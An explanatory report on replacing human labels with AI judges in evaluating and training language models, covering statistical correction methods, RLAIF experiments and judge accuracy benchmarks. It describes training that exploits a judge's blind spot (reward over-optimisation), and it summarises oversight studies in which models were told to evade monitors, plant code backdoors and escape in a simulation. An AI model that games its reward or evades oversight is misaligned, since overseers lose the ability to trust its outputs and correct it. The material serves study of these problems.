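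Interval width shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so the 5,000 AI-labelled examples narrowed the interval about as much as 75 more human-labelled ones would have. The first 500 gave most of that benefit, equal to about 50 human-labelled examples. Von Däniken and colleagues attribute the small gain to the judge's many false positives, which included accepting 43% of one system's wrong answers. Their method corrects for the judge's error rates, so this isn't purely a case of the bias floor. But it has to estimate those rates from the 200 human-labelled examples, and AI labels alone cannot make that estimate more precise.

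### Correcting many AI labels with a few human ones

The standard method for combining AI and human labels is prediction-powered inference (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023). The AI judge labels everything, people label a small random sample, and the developer uses the average difference between the AI and human labels on that sample to correct the AI average.

Suppose an AI judge marks 70% of 10,000 answers as correct. People check 200 other answers, picked at random from the same source, and mark 60% as correct. The judge marks 68% of those 200 as correct, so it overestimates the share of correct answers by eight points. Subtracting those eight points from 70% gives a corrected estimate of 62%.

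The correction is useful because the difference between the human and AI labels often varies less than the human labels themselves. If the AI judge and the people disagree on 30 of the 200 answers, the corrected estimate has a typical error of 2.7 points, compared with 3.5 points for the human labels alone. Without the judge, the developer would need about 325 human labels to get the same accuracy. If the AI labels are given a weight of about 0.7 instead of 1, the estimate becomes as accurate as one from about 370 human labels.

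With the best weight, the AI labels can't make the estimate worse on average, since a useless judge gets a weight of zero. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) adds the condition that the predictions must not depend on the data used to correct them. A developer who has tuned the judge's instructions on the 200 human labels needs a new sample for the correction, because the judge will look better on the old one than it is.

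The number of human labels an AI judge saves depends on the correlation between its scores and human scores. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, calculate this saving for comparing two translation systems. With plenty of AI scores, the share of human labels saved is roughly the square of the correlation between the human and AI score differences. If the square is 0.4, the developer needs about 40% fewer human labels. Even a judge that tends to prefer the worse translation can save labels, because the method can give its scores a negative weight.

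### A ceiling of two

Dorner and colleagues prove that this saving is tightly limited for the newest models. If the judge is no more accurate than the model it assesses, AI labels can at most halve the number of human labels needed. A developer who needs 1,000 without a judge will need at least 500 with one, even if AI labels are free and unlimited.

The theorem applies under these conditions:

- The true score and the judge's score are both yes or no, such as "correct" or "incorrect".
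- People label a random sample, and the final estimate has to be unbiased.
- The estimate uses only the scores and ignores the content of the prompts.
- The judge agrees with the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the model answers correctly.

The last condition explains why the ceiling is so low. If a model is right 90% of the time, a judge that marks every answer correct agrees with the truth 90% of the time but provides no information. Another judge of the same model's answers, with 85% agreement, might accept 90% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones. Its labels would make the human sample only 8% more valuable. In the earlier example, agreement was also 85%, but the model was right only 60% of the time, and the AI labels nearly doubled the value of the human ones.

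The ceiling is consistent with the earlier result that four labels with 25% error can replace one accurate label, because that result assumes the developer already knows the judge's error rate. The ceiling applies when the developer has to learn the judge's errors from the human sample, and may have to do so again for every new model. In that case, a judge with 25% random error can save at most about a quarter of the human labels on evenly balanced data.

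In tests on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and MT-Bench, a set of chatbot questions, Dorner and colleagues found gains below a factor of two in nearly every case, and often far below. With yes/no scores, the only exception was leading models judging the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The false-positive problem in *The RAT* also fits this theory. For the share of correct answers, the judge's error rates imply a gain of at most about 21%, and the interval narrowed as much as it would have with 17% more human labels.

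A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model raises the ceiling from two to four, and one that makes a tenth as many raises it to 20. A developer can also accept a little bias in return for less random variation. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) do this in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* by limiting the judge's error rates to a plausible range. Their method reduced squared error by up to about 9%, or 30% when they also grouped answers by the judge's confidence, and it helped most when human labels were few. These savings are useful but much smaller than the price ratios suggest.

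Dorner and colleagues point out that the ceiling applies to any cheap and biased evaluator, AI or human, including crowdworkers who stand in for experts.

### From measuring a model to training it

The theorem concerns evaluation, which estimates a model's average score. Training aims to make better answers more likely, and there is no proof that the ceiling of two applies to it. If a judge adds a point to every answer's score, its estimate of the average is wrong, but the ranking of the answers doesn't change and neither does the training.

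The calculation for random errors carries over fairly well. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) show in *Provably Robust DPO* that, for a one-stage training method, flipping labels at a known rate e raises the upper bound on the trained model's shortfall by a factor of 1 / (1 − 2e). Since the bound shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, a 25% error rate again calls for four times as many. The proof assumes a simplified model and starting answers that cover the range of possibilities well. Van Rooyen and Williamson's bounds for training classifiers are less exact, and imply that a 25% error rate requires between two and four times as many labels.

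Random errors may do even less harm when the judge scores answers during training. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analyse a common algorithm that scores several answers to one prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In their theory, the model keeps improving as long as the judge is more likely to accept a correct answer than a wrong one. As long as this holds, a less accurate judge slows training but doesn't change the end result. If the judge is more likely to accept wrong answers than correct ones, training makes the model worse. They confirmed this pattern by training a small model to write Python code with deliberately corrupted rewards.

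The judge in *The RAT* accepted 88% of the same system's correct answers and 43% of its wrong ones. That made it of little use for measuring the system, but according to this theory it could still be used to train one.

The theory assumes that every wrong answer is equally likely to be accepted, which is probably not true of a real judge. Rad and colleagues also note that error rates can change during training and that checks tend to get worse on harder problems. In programming, for example, tests may cover so little of a difficult task that passing them is almost no evidence that the code works.

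Prediction-powered inference, at least in its basic form, doesn't solve this problem for training. Training reinforces individual answers, and the method can show that a judge overrates answers by eight points on average, but not which answers it got wrong.

### Why training finds the judge's errors

A judge might accept 90% of correct answers and only 10% of wrong ones, yet accept every wrong answer written in one confident style. Wrong answers in that style then earn a higher average reward than correct answers. If the model produces the style even occasionally, the training algorithm will make it more common, whether or not the model has any information about the judge's weakness. Liu and colleagues explain that the penalty for drifting from the starting point is meant to limit this.

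A small calculation shows how over-optimisation follows. Suppose that before training, 90% of a model's answers are mediocre, with a true quality of 5 out of 10. Another 9% are good, with a quality of 8, and the last 1% are bad, with a quality of 2. The bad answers contain a trick that makes the judge give them 10, but the judge scores all the others correctly.

In the standard theory, which Chowdhury and colleagues also use, ideal training multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(score/β), where β is the strength of the drift penalty, and then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

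| Training | Judge's average score | True average quality | Answers the judge scores correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3 | 5.2 | 99% |
| Strong penalty (β = 2) | 6.3 | 5.6 | 91% |
| Medium penalty (β = 1) | 8.1 | 5.2 | 65% |
| Weak penalty (β = 0.5) | 9.7 | 2.9 | 14% |

With a strong penalty, the model improves because good answers become more common faster than the trick does. As the penalty weakens, the judge's score keeps rising while quality falls below its starting level. A developer who tested the judge before training would have found it 99% accurate, but that figure is an average over the answers the model wrote before training, and training changes those answers.

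Two judges that are both 99% accurate can therefore have very different effects, depending on whether their errors are scattered at random or all involve one trick. Testing the judge on answers from late in the training run would reveal the problem, but this requires new human labels or another source of correct answers. Reward models trained on human labels have the same weakness, as Meta found with its twelfth version.

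### When checking is easier than doing

Checking an answer is often easier than producing it, which is the idea behind RLHF and the main theoretical reason for optimism about AI feedback. Finding the two prime factors of 8,051 by hand takes a while, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051 with one multiplication. Researchers call the difference between a model's ability to produce good answers and its ability to recognise them the generation-verification gap. Where the gap is large, a model can usefully judge answers it could rarely write, including those of a somewhat stronger model.

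Dorner and colleagues' ceiling also rises when a task is much easier to check than to do, because the judge makes fewer mistakes than the model it assesses. But a program could check the factors of 8,051 without an AI judge, so AI feedback is most useful for tasks that are easier to check than to do but still take some judgement to check.

The gap can disappear on tasks that are hard to check. Suppose a judge assesses each step of a proof correctly 99% of the time and rejects the proof if it objects to any step. If its errors are independent, it will reject 63% of correct 100-step proofs. A judge can also share the misconceptions of the model it checks, especially if they are the same model, and so accept the mistakes those misconceptions cause.

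*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measured how well weaker models can oversee stronger ones that are trying to defeat them. It used Elo ratings, a chess scale on which a 400-point lead means a 91% chance of winning. Each model had a general rating, based on how often users preferred its answers, and separate ratings for overseeing and for evading oversight in four games.

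Engels and colleagues then estimated how likely the overseer was to succeed against a model 400 points stronger in general ability. They allowed for a chain of oversight, in which each model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the next overseer.

| Game | The overseer's task | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden enemy in a group of players | 13.5% |
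| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulation | 9.4% |

Debate has the best result, but a judge guessing between the two sides would also be right about half the time. The chances of success fall as the gap in ability grows. The tests used models from 2025 or earlier that were told to evade oversight, so the percentages don't predict how accurately a current judge would label ordinary answers.

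The trends matter more for AI feedback. In debate, judges improved with general ability while debaters did not get better at misleading them, so a developer could hope to keep up by using stronger judges. In the code game, greater ability helped models more when attacking than when overseeing, mainly because stronger models wrote working backdoors more often. Their working backdoors were no harder to detect than those of weaker models.

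## Training experiments that replace human labels with AI labels

The most direct way to test whether AI labels train a model as well as human labels do is to train the same model twice and change only who labels the pairs of answers. In the best-known experiment of this kind, Lee and colleagues found in 2023 that the two sets of labels produced about equally good models. Later experiments complicate that result, partly because much of the benefit of AI feedback can come from copying a stronger model.

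### One pipeline, two sets of labels

The model in training was the smallest version of Google's PaLM 2. Lee and colleagues took existing human labels for three tasks: about 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries from OpenAI, and more than 40,000 comparisons each for helpful and for harmless dialogue from Anthropic. The largest PaLM 2 model then relabelled the same pairs. Each set of labels trained its own reward model, and each reward model trained its own assistant with the same algorithm. (For summaries, the two reward models started from slightly different checkpoints, in each case the one that worked better with those labels.)

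People then compared the results on about 2,000 test prompts, with three raters per prompt. For summaries and helpfulness, the table shows the share of comparisons in which raters preferred the trained model to the baseline, the same model before reinforcement learning. For harmlessness, it shows the share of answers they called harmless.

| Task | AI labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 71% | 73% |
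| Summaries, corrected for length | 59% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue | 63% | 64% |
| Helpful dialogue, corrected for length | 61% | 61% |
| Harmless dialogue | 88% | 76% |
| Harmless dialogue, corrected for length | 91% | 78% |

When raters compared the two trained models directly, they chose the one trained on AI labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful dialogue. Neither figure differs significantly from an even split.

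Raters tend to prefer longer summaries, and both trained models wrote summaries nearly a quarter longer than the baseline's. Correcting for length lowers the win rate against the baseline from 71% to 59% for AI labels and from 73% to 61% for human labels. The two kinds of label still perform about equally, but with improvements this small, any difference between them would be hard to see. On a fourth dataset, of human preferences collected at Stanford, neither kind of label produced a meaningful improvement after correcting for length.

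Harmlessness, where the baseline scored 64%, is the only task on which AI labels clearly did better than human labels. But raters judged only whether each answer was harmful, so a model can score well by refusing to answer. The human labels also came from an older Anthropic dataset, so the result doesn't show that AI labels would beat new human labels collected with clearer instructions.

The effect of replacing human labels with AI labels can also depend on the training method. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) compares labels that a small classifier infers from a language model's internal activations with 50,000 original labels from Anthropic's dialogue data. People preferred the model trained on the inferred labels when the training method was IPO, but the model trained on the original labels when it was DPO, another one-stage method.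 The human evaluation was small, but an AI judge favored the same model as people did in all six comparisons.

### Weaker judges did nearly as well

The largest PaLM 2 model agreed with human labels 78% of the time for summaries, but only 69% for helpfulness and 72% for harmlessness, even with the best instructions that Lee and colleagues found. The AI labels did best in training on harmlessness, although they disagreed with the human labels on that task 28% of the time.

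For reward models too, agreement with human labels is only a rough guide to how well the trained model will turn out. On held-out pairs of helpful answers, the reward model trained on human labels predicted the human choice 76% of the time, against 68% for the one trained on AI labels, yet the resulting assistants were about equally good. This comparison favours the human-trained reward model, because the test labels came from the same source as its training labels. But when two reward models were trained on different sets of AI labels for summaries, the one that predicted human choices better (77.9% against 74.2%) still led to worse summaries after training.

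Lee and colleagues also used the smallest PaLM 2 model, which was no larger than the model being trained, as the judge. It agreed with human labels only 62.7% of the time and had a strong position bias. When the researchers reversed the order of the two summaries, it chose the summary in the same position 56% of the time, compared with 18% for the largest model. Even so, raters preferred the model trained on its labels to the baseline 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the model trained on the largest judge's labels. Corrected for length, both figures were 59%.

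The size of the dataset may explain this. If the smallest judge's disagreements with people were random errors, each of its labels would be worth about 0.06 of an accurate one, by the formula in the previous section. The whole dataset would be worth about 6,000 accurate labels, which may be enough to learn what makes a good short summary. Averaging the judge's preferences over both orders of the summaries also helps, because a judge that always picks the first summary then gives a label near 50–50 instead of a confident mistake. On a harder task, where fewer pairs are available and the judge's errors are less random, a weak judge would probably harm training more.

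The same small judge worked better when it scored answers directly during training. Raters preferred the model trained this way to the baseline 74% of the time, and to the model trained through a reward model 60% of the time (56% at equal length). Lee and colleagues suggest this is because the reward model loses some of the judge's information and becomes outdated as training proceeds.

Combining human and AI labels didn't help. A reward model trained on both led to a 71% win rate over the baseline, compared with 74% for human labels alone, and the difference wasn't significant. But people and the AI could both label any pair, so the experiment didn't test whether people are more useful when they label only the pairs that an AI judge gets wrong.

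### Copying the judge instead of asking its opinion

AI feedback can appear to work well simply because the judge is a better model than the one in training. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) tested this in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*. At the time, many open models first learned to imitate answers from GPT-3.5 and then trained on preferences from the stronger GPT-4. The second stage usually improved them a great deal. For comparison, the researchers had models imitate GPT-4 from the beginning.

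The experiments used about 46,000 prompts and several base models, including Llama, Mistral and Yi. In the feedback version, a model learned from GPT-3.5's answers on 10% of the prompts and from GPT-4's preferences on the other 90%. In the imitation version, it learned from GPT-4's answers on all the prompts and received no feedback.

For nearly every base model, AI feedback raised the win rate by more than ten percentage points over training on GPT-3.5's answers alone. But training on GPT-4's answers alone did as well as feedback or better for every model. When GPT-4 supplied both the answers and the preferences, the feedback stage added almost nothing. Replacing GPT-4 with Claude produced the same pattern. GPT-4 or Claude also judged the final results, using the same instructions as in the feedback stage, which should have favored the models trained with feedback.

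Sharma and colleagues explain this with a simple simulation. There are 100 possible answers. The model in training mostly writes answers around the 40th percentile for quality, while the stronger model mostly writes answers around the 80th. Feedback can only reinforce answers that appear in the comparisons. If the weaker model almost never writes an answer at the 80th percentile, even perfect preferences won't teach it to write one, but training it to imitate the stronger model's answers will.

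Developers using RLHF collect comparisons from people because these are cheaper than written answers, but for an AI model the two cost about the same. At Claude Sonnet 5.5's current prices, writing a 300-token answer to a 100-token question costs 0.32 cents. Reading two such answers in both orders costs 0.28 cents, not counting any instructions or reasoning. A developer who can use a stronger model may therefore do better to pay for its answers than for its comparisons.

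The developer of the strongest model can't use imitation, because it has no better model to imitate. Lee and colleagues' test with the smallest judge also suggests that feedback can do more than transfer ability from a larger model. In their helpfulness experiment, the judge and the starting model were the same, and raters preferred the trained version 66% of the time. Sharma and colleagues' results show that an improvement after AI feedback may be small compared with what imitation would have achieved. They didn't test human labels, so their results don't show that human feedback would have done better.

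### A $29 dataset against a $316 one

A more recent experiment tests AI labels on a task where people often disagree. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to detect hostility to immigrants in German TikTok comments. These small models assign each comment to one of two categories and don't write answers as an assistant does. The hard part is separating hostility towards immigrants from criticism of immigration policy.

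Six crowdworkers labelled 5,000 comments. The researchers used 3,800 for training and the other 1,200, each labelled by several people, for testing. GPT-5.2 labelled a pool of almost 26,000 comments, including the same 5,000. A human label cost 8.3 cents and an AI label about a tenth of a cent. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and account for both missed cases and false alarms. Each row is for a different starting model.

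| Starting model | 3,800 human labels ($316) | 3,800 AI labels ($4) | 24,774 AI labels (about $29) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernGBERT | 0.726 | 0.760 | 0.771 |
| gbert-base | 0.735 | 0.736 | 0.759 |
| xlm-r-base | 0.725 | 0.724 | 0.752 |
| german-bert | 0.740 | 0.736 | 0.718 |

With equal numbers of labels, the AI labels were about as good as the human ones. With the larger AI dataset, three of the four classifiers beat those trained on human labels, at a tenth of the cost. The exception, german-bert, did worse with 24,774 AI labels than with 3,800. Labels from Qwen3.5, an open model, were less effective, and even the full set only roughly matched the human labels.

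The AI result is more impressive because the test labels were the crowdworkers' majority votes, so any systematic difference between GPT-5.2 and the crowd counted against GPT-5.2. An expert relabelled 120 of the test comments and agreed with the majority on 88% of them.

The wording of the task had a large effect. Crowdworkers and GPT-5.2 answered two questions: whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration, and whether it portrayed immigrants negatively. When Hakimi and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 for a single overall judgement, it marked 30% of the pool as hostile instead of 22%, and classifiers trained on 3,800 of those labels scored 0.018 to 0.050 lower. People had also disagreed much more in an early trial with a single question. On comments about border control, though, every version of the AI judge marked comments as hostile more often than people did, by 45 to 63 percentage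 points.

### Sending the hard items to people

If AI labels are wrong on only a few items, a developer could have the AI judge label everything and pay people to correct the difficult cases. But the developer would need a way to find those cases without knowing the right answers.

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft project, uses a reward model to find AI labels that are probably wrong. GPT-4o first labels every pair. The reward model learns from those labels, then scores the same pairs. If its scores fit GPT-4o's label well, the label is probably right. If they strongly contradict the label, a program reverses it without human review. People label the pairs that fall just short of the point where labels are reversed. In the next round, a new reward model is trained with each human label counted four times and the most doubtful AI labels removed.

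People labelled about 9,700 (6%) of Anthropic's dialogue pairs and about 6,500 (7%) of OpenAI's summary pairs. Lee and colleagues estimated that a human summary label costs 67 cents. At that price, the 6,500 summary labels would cost about $4,400, compared with $62,000 for the whole dataset. Accuracy on new pairs rose from GPT-4o's 74.7% to the reward model's 89.6% for dialogue, and from 78.8% to 88.0% for summaries.

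The researchers then trained a small assistant on each set of labels. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged how often each assistant's answers beat those of the same model before preference training.

| Labels used in training | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with people labelling random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with people labelling selected pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
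| Original human labels | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| Human labels after automatic correction | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The last row is the "human" standard in the experiment. Xu and colleagues considered the original datasets too noisy, so they trained a reward model on the human labels and reversed every label that it contradicted, which was 25% of them for dialogue and 20% for summaries. They treated the corrected labels as the truth and used them whenever their method called for a human label. The corrections had therefore already removed the judgements that are hard for a reward model to learn. That probably makes the method look better than it would with real raters, whose labels would be closer to the originals.

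GPT-4o's labels did almost as well as the original human labels, with 49.2% against 51.0% for dialogue and 59.2% against 59.4% for summaries. With 4,000 test prompts, differences of this size could be chance. The experiment is therefore better evidence for cleaning up labels, whoever gave them, than for the special value of human judgement. Choosing the pairs well matters, since the same number of labels on random pairs helped much less, and so do the extra weight and the filtering. In a separate test on dialogue, five rounds with both raised accuracy from 75.0% to 87.7%, while five rounds of human labels without them reached only 75.8%.

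In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used human labels mainly to guide AI judges while building a very large dataset for reward models. They gathered 40 million existing pairs, most of them with text written by AI models. In the first stage, which covered about a million pairs, people carefully checked a sample. The researchers used this sample to find the kinds of pair that the current reward model got wrong, then collected more pairs like them. AI judges assessed these new pairs, using similar human-labelled pairs as examples. In the second stage, AI judges and reward models handled all the remaining pairs alone, so people checked fewer than 3% of the pairs overall.

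In a test of one round of this process, filtering new pairs with AI judges alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could be chance. Human checking added 2.3 points, and showing the AI judges similar human-labelled examples added 0.9. In an earlier version of the project, adding 12 million unchecked pairs gave no improvement over the first small dataset alone, as one would expect if many of the labels shared the same biases.

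But the people in this project had a lot of help. AI models wrote guidelines for each pair, and annotators could use search engines and AI assistants. They had to look up factual claims and have an AI model run any code. The researchers measured how much each kind of help contributed, starting from a score of 71.0:

- People who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the score by 0.4 points.
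- People who also saw the AI-written guidelines raised it by 1.1 points.
- People who also had search engines and AI assistants raised it by 3.2 points.

Unaided human judgement was therefore only slightly more useful than AI judgement alone. Most of the gain came from people using tools that could check the answer. Today's AI judges can also search and run code, and Liu and colleagues note that they couldn't afford to use the newest reasoning models for large-scale labelling, so the gap they found may have narrowed since.

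### When confidence is a poor guide

A simpler way to divide the work is to send people the items on which a model is least confident. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this at the furniture retailer Wayfair in *The Differential Reasoning Router*. An AI model had to decide whether a product image met 11 rules for use as the main picture. It was right 68% of the time when it answered immediately and 69% when it reasoned first. Sending people the 20% of images on which the model stated the least confidence raised accuracy to 82.0%. A router trained to predict the model's mistakes sent people 21.7% of the images and reached 82.8%.

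Some of this gain is automatic, because the researchers counted every image that a person reviewed as correct. Sending a random 21.7% of images to human reviewers would have raised accuracy to about 76%, so choosing them well added roughly seven points. About 22% of the AI decisions that nobody reviewed were wrong. The router saved computing but was barely better than stated confidence at finding mistakes, and both methods missed more than half of them.

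Hakimi and colleagues also measured the share of each classifier's mistakes that it made with more than 90% confidence. This was 2–14% for classifiers trained on human labels, 11–30% for those trained on GPT-5.2's labels, and 21–39% for those trained on Qwen3.5's. If a platform sent moderators only comments below 90% confidence, they would not see up to 14% of the mistakes made by a classifier trained on human labels, or up to 39% of those made by one trained on AI labels.

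One possible reason is that AI judges are more consistent than people. Crowdworkers disagree about borderline comments, which makes a classifier trained on their labels less confident about those comments, while an AI judge may label them all the same way. The AI-trained classifiers in this comparison also had six and a half times as many training examples, which may account for some of their higher confidence.

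The same study also tested four ways for a classifier to choose which comments people should label, and none was reliably better than choosing at random. The pool contained only comments about immigration, which may have left little for the methods to find. Still, this result and the confident mistakes suggest a developer should have people check a random sample of the items the system rates as easy.

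### How hard the tasks were

Almost all of this evidence concerns short material. The summaries took a minute or less to judge, and half of the TikTok comments had 14 words or fewer. The *Skywork-Reward-V2* data includes harder tasks than the rest, since about a third of it concerns programming and 7.5% mathematics. But annotators could often check those answers by running the code or looking up a fact, so many of the difficult tasks were not difficult to judge.

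The same project has some evidence on tasks that are hard to define. In the researchers' quality check, labels from people alone had an agreement rate of 81% on questions with a fairly objective answer, compared with 75% for labels from AI judges alone. On subjective questions the rates were 76% and 63%, so the gap grew from 6 percentage points to 13. The full process, which combined people with AI judges, reached 93% on the objective questions and 84% on the subjective ones.

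Several projects from 2026 study expert judgement, though they don't simply replace human labels with AI labels. *TIGER* (2026) trains a separate reward model for each of two researchers with PhD-level training, who each rated 2,000 research ideas, and each of three AI models that also rated ideas. Only the AI raters' reward models received a literature review as well, so the experiment can't show which labels were better. It does show that AI judges aren't interchangeable, so the choice of judge partly determines what counts as good when a task has no settled standard. A reward model trained on Gemini 3.7 Flash's ratings predicted that model's preferences 8 percentage points better than one trained on GPT-5.6 Terra's ratings.

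*Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026) compares which of two pieces of code experts and AI models prefer on a given quality, without assuming that either group is correct. In a sample of 20 pairs where at least one expert disagreed with GPT-5, the model's reasoning was often brittle. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) trains reward models on scientists' ratings of hypotheses, then tests both these models and AI judges by how well they match other human ratings. This measures agreement with scientists, which may differ from whether a hypothesis turns out to be true.

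Directly comparing AI and expert labels on hard-to-check work would require a standard more reliable than either. Lee and colleagues could ask ordinary readers which summary they preferred, but such readers can't judge whether a model trained on AI labels writes sounder proofs. One solution would be to use problems whose solutions a proof checker can verify, and to hide the checker's results from both the experts and the AI judge. The experts and the AI judge would label the same written proofs, researchers would train a separate model on each set of labels, and the checker would score the two models' proofs. At the $360 per judgement estimated earlier for a long technical report, even 1,000 expert labels would cost $360,000.

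## How accurate AI judges are as tasks get harder

Researchers test AI judges on work harder than short summaries and comments by giving them answers whose quality a program, a mathematician or a group of experts has already established, and counting how often the judges rate them correctly. AI judges tend to do well on questions they could answer themselves and much worse on questions near the limit of their ability. On research proposals, where experts often disagree, they have done little better than guessing.

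### A right answer against a wrong one

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on 350 pairs of answers to difficult questions from college-level exams, logic puzzles, and mathematics and programming contests. GPT-4o answered each question several times. The researchers kept the questions it got right only some of the time, then paired a correct answer with an incorrect one. Because the same model wrote both, a judge couldn't rely on differences in style.

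One question is how many bits a noisy channel can carry when its total output has a given power. The correct answer is 0.5 bits, found by subtracting the noise power from the total to get the signal power. Counting all of the output power as signal gives the wrong answer, 0.79 bits. Both answers are fluent and use the same formula, so the judge has to notice that one of them uses the wrong signal power.

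Each judge judged every pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts counted as wrong. Guessing at random each time would therefore score 25%, not 50%. GPT-4o scored 51% with a simple instruction and 57% when it wrote its own answer first. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64%. Models trained to reason at length did better. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75%, and o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting scored 81% and judged all 42 programming pairs correctly.

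Four of the models also tried to solve the questions themselves. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64.6% of them and judged 64.3% of the pairs correctly, while GPT-4o solved 54.6% and judged 56.6% correctly. Judging was therefore hardly easier than solving overall, but this varied by subject. All four models were better at judging than solving in mathematics and worse in programming, where Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 64% of the problems but judged only 26% of the pairs correctly.

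All of these models are now old. Current models can answer most questions of this kind, so they would probably score well above o3-mini's 81%. But the pairs came from questions near the limit of GPT-4o's ability, so a high score on them is weak evidence that a current model can judge answers to questions near the limit of its own ability.

### Hard for everyone or hard for the judge

A question can be hard for every judge (absolute difficulty) or hard for a particular judge given its ability (relative difficulty). A second experiment by Tan and colleagues helps separate the two. They built another 270 pairs in the same way, this time from answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

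| Judge | Pairs written by GPT-4o | Pairs written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.3% | 44.8% |
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 53.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 52.3% | 45.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.9% | 36.7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 33.1% | 32.2% |

Every judge did worse on the second set, so those pairs were somewhat harder for all of them. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell by almost 20 points, while the others lost between one and seven. It ranked first at judging GPT-4o's answers but third at judging its own.

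Each new generation of models makes old tasks easier to judge. But a developer training the strongest model has no stronger judge to use, and it most wants to train on the questions that model still gets wrong. The tasks it needs judged therefore stay hard for the judge, even as models improve.

An AI judge can be too weak even when it is given the correct answer. In *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter than the Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) cleaned up Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 olympiad problems, and had five models attempt the 4,181 that suit automatic grading. Two AI judges then compared every answer with the reference answer: Omni-Judge, which came with the original dataset, and GPT-5 mini.

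The two judges disagreed on 338 of GPT-5's answers, or 8%. Two mathematicians examined 100 of these cases. Excluding those with a faulty problem or reference answer, they found that Omni-Judge was wrong 96.4% of the time, usually because it treated equal expressions as different. In one case, the reference answer was a long sum, which GPT-5 had simplified to n(n + 1)/3, rounded up. The two expressions are equal for every n (for n = 3, both give 4), but Omni-Judge rejected the answer because their structures differed.

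The two judges' accuracy estimates differed more on harder problems. Omni-Judge put Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy 3 points lower than GPT-5 mini did on the easiest problems and 12 points lower on the hardest. But it put Kimi K2 Thinking's accuracy 4 points higher than GPT-5 mini did on the hardest problems. Because the errors differ by model, they don't cancel out when a developer compares models. Gemini moved into first place when GPT-5 mini did the grading.

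GPT-5 mini is a smaller model than GPT-5. A judge doesn't have to be as capable as the model it grades if it has a correct reference answer and is good enough at mathematics to compare the model's answer with it.

### Vaguer requests with the same expected answer

Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *AgentJudgeBench*, tested how AI judges perform as tasks get harder. They generated 3,808 tasks for AI agents in business settings such as IT support and contract management. In each task, a user makes a request and the agent plans which of 8 to 19 available software tools to use. The expected plan has two to five steps. Every request has an easy, a medium and a hard version.

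Five models wrote plans, and six judges marked them. A judge gave each plan 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of four criteria: its choice of tools, the inputs it gave them, the order of the steps, and how fully it covered the request. A program marked the plans on the same criteria by comparing each plan with the expected one. Each judge's score was 100% minus the average gap between its marks and the program's.

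Every judge did worse on harder requests. The average score fell by 8 points from easy to hard requests when the judge could see the expected plan, and by 12 points when it couldn't. Without the plan, all six judges averaged between 77% and 82% on hard requests, even though they ranged from a 20-billion-parameter model to GPT-5.4. Verma and colleagues call this a structural ceiling that a more capable judge cannot overcome.

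However, the researchers made requests in this test harder in an unusual way, by wording them more vaguely while keeping the expected plan the same. A vague request can have several good answers, so the program may mark down a sensible plan and any judge that accepts it.

In one hard request, a user asks whether a purchase of $184.73 is unusual for them. The expected plan checks the time, then the amount, then combines the results. Llama 3.3 70B planned to check the amount first, which should work just as well because neither check depends on the other. The program gave the plan only a third of the marks for order, while the judge QwQ-32B gave it full marks. This disagreement reduced the judge's score for the task to 83%, although its verdict was arguably better than the program's.

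Faults like this explain some of the judges' shortfall, but probably not most of it. One person reviewed the program's marks on 120 hard requests and accepted 92.7% of them. Even if the judges had lost full credit on every disputed mark, that would account for only about 7 of the 21 points they lost on hard requests without the expected plan. The reviewer saw the program's marks before deciding, which may have made agreement more likely.

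The larger problem is that most of the plans were good, so a judge could score well by approving everything. A judge that gave every plan full marks would score the same as the models' average mark, which Verma and colleagues report. The table compares this imaginary judge with the real ones, averaged over the five models.

| Judge | Easy requests | Hard requests |
|---|---|---|
| Six judges who see the expected plan | 88.9% | 80.9% |
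| Six judges who don't see it | 90.5% | 78.6% |
| Full marks for every plan | 88.9% | 75.5% |

The last row could be off by about a point because of how the researchers averaged the marks. Still, the real judges that weren't given the expected plan beat it by less than 2 points on easy requests and about 3 on hard ones. On hard requests answered by Llama 3.3 70B, the six judges scored between 83.3% and 84.6%, while giving full marks to everything would have scored 84.5%.

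The 12-point drop therefore mostly reflects the models writing worse plans for vaguer requests while the judges kept approving them. It isn't good evidence that judging became harder, since these judges added little on easy requests either. Six judges that approve nearly everything will also get nearly the same score, whatever their ability.

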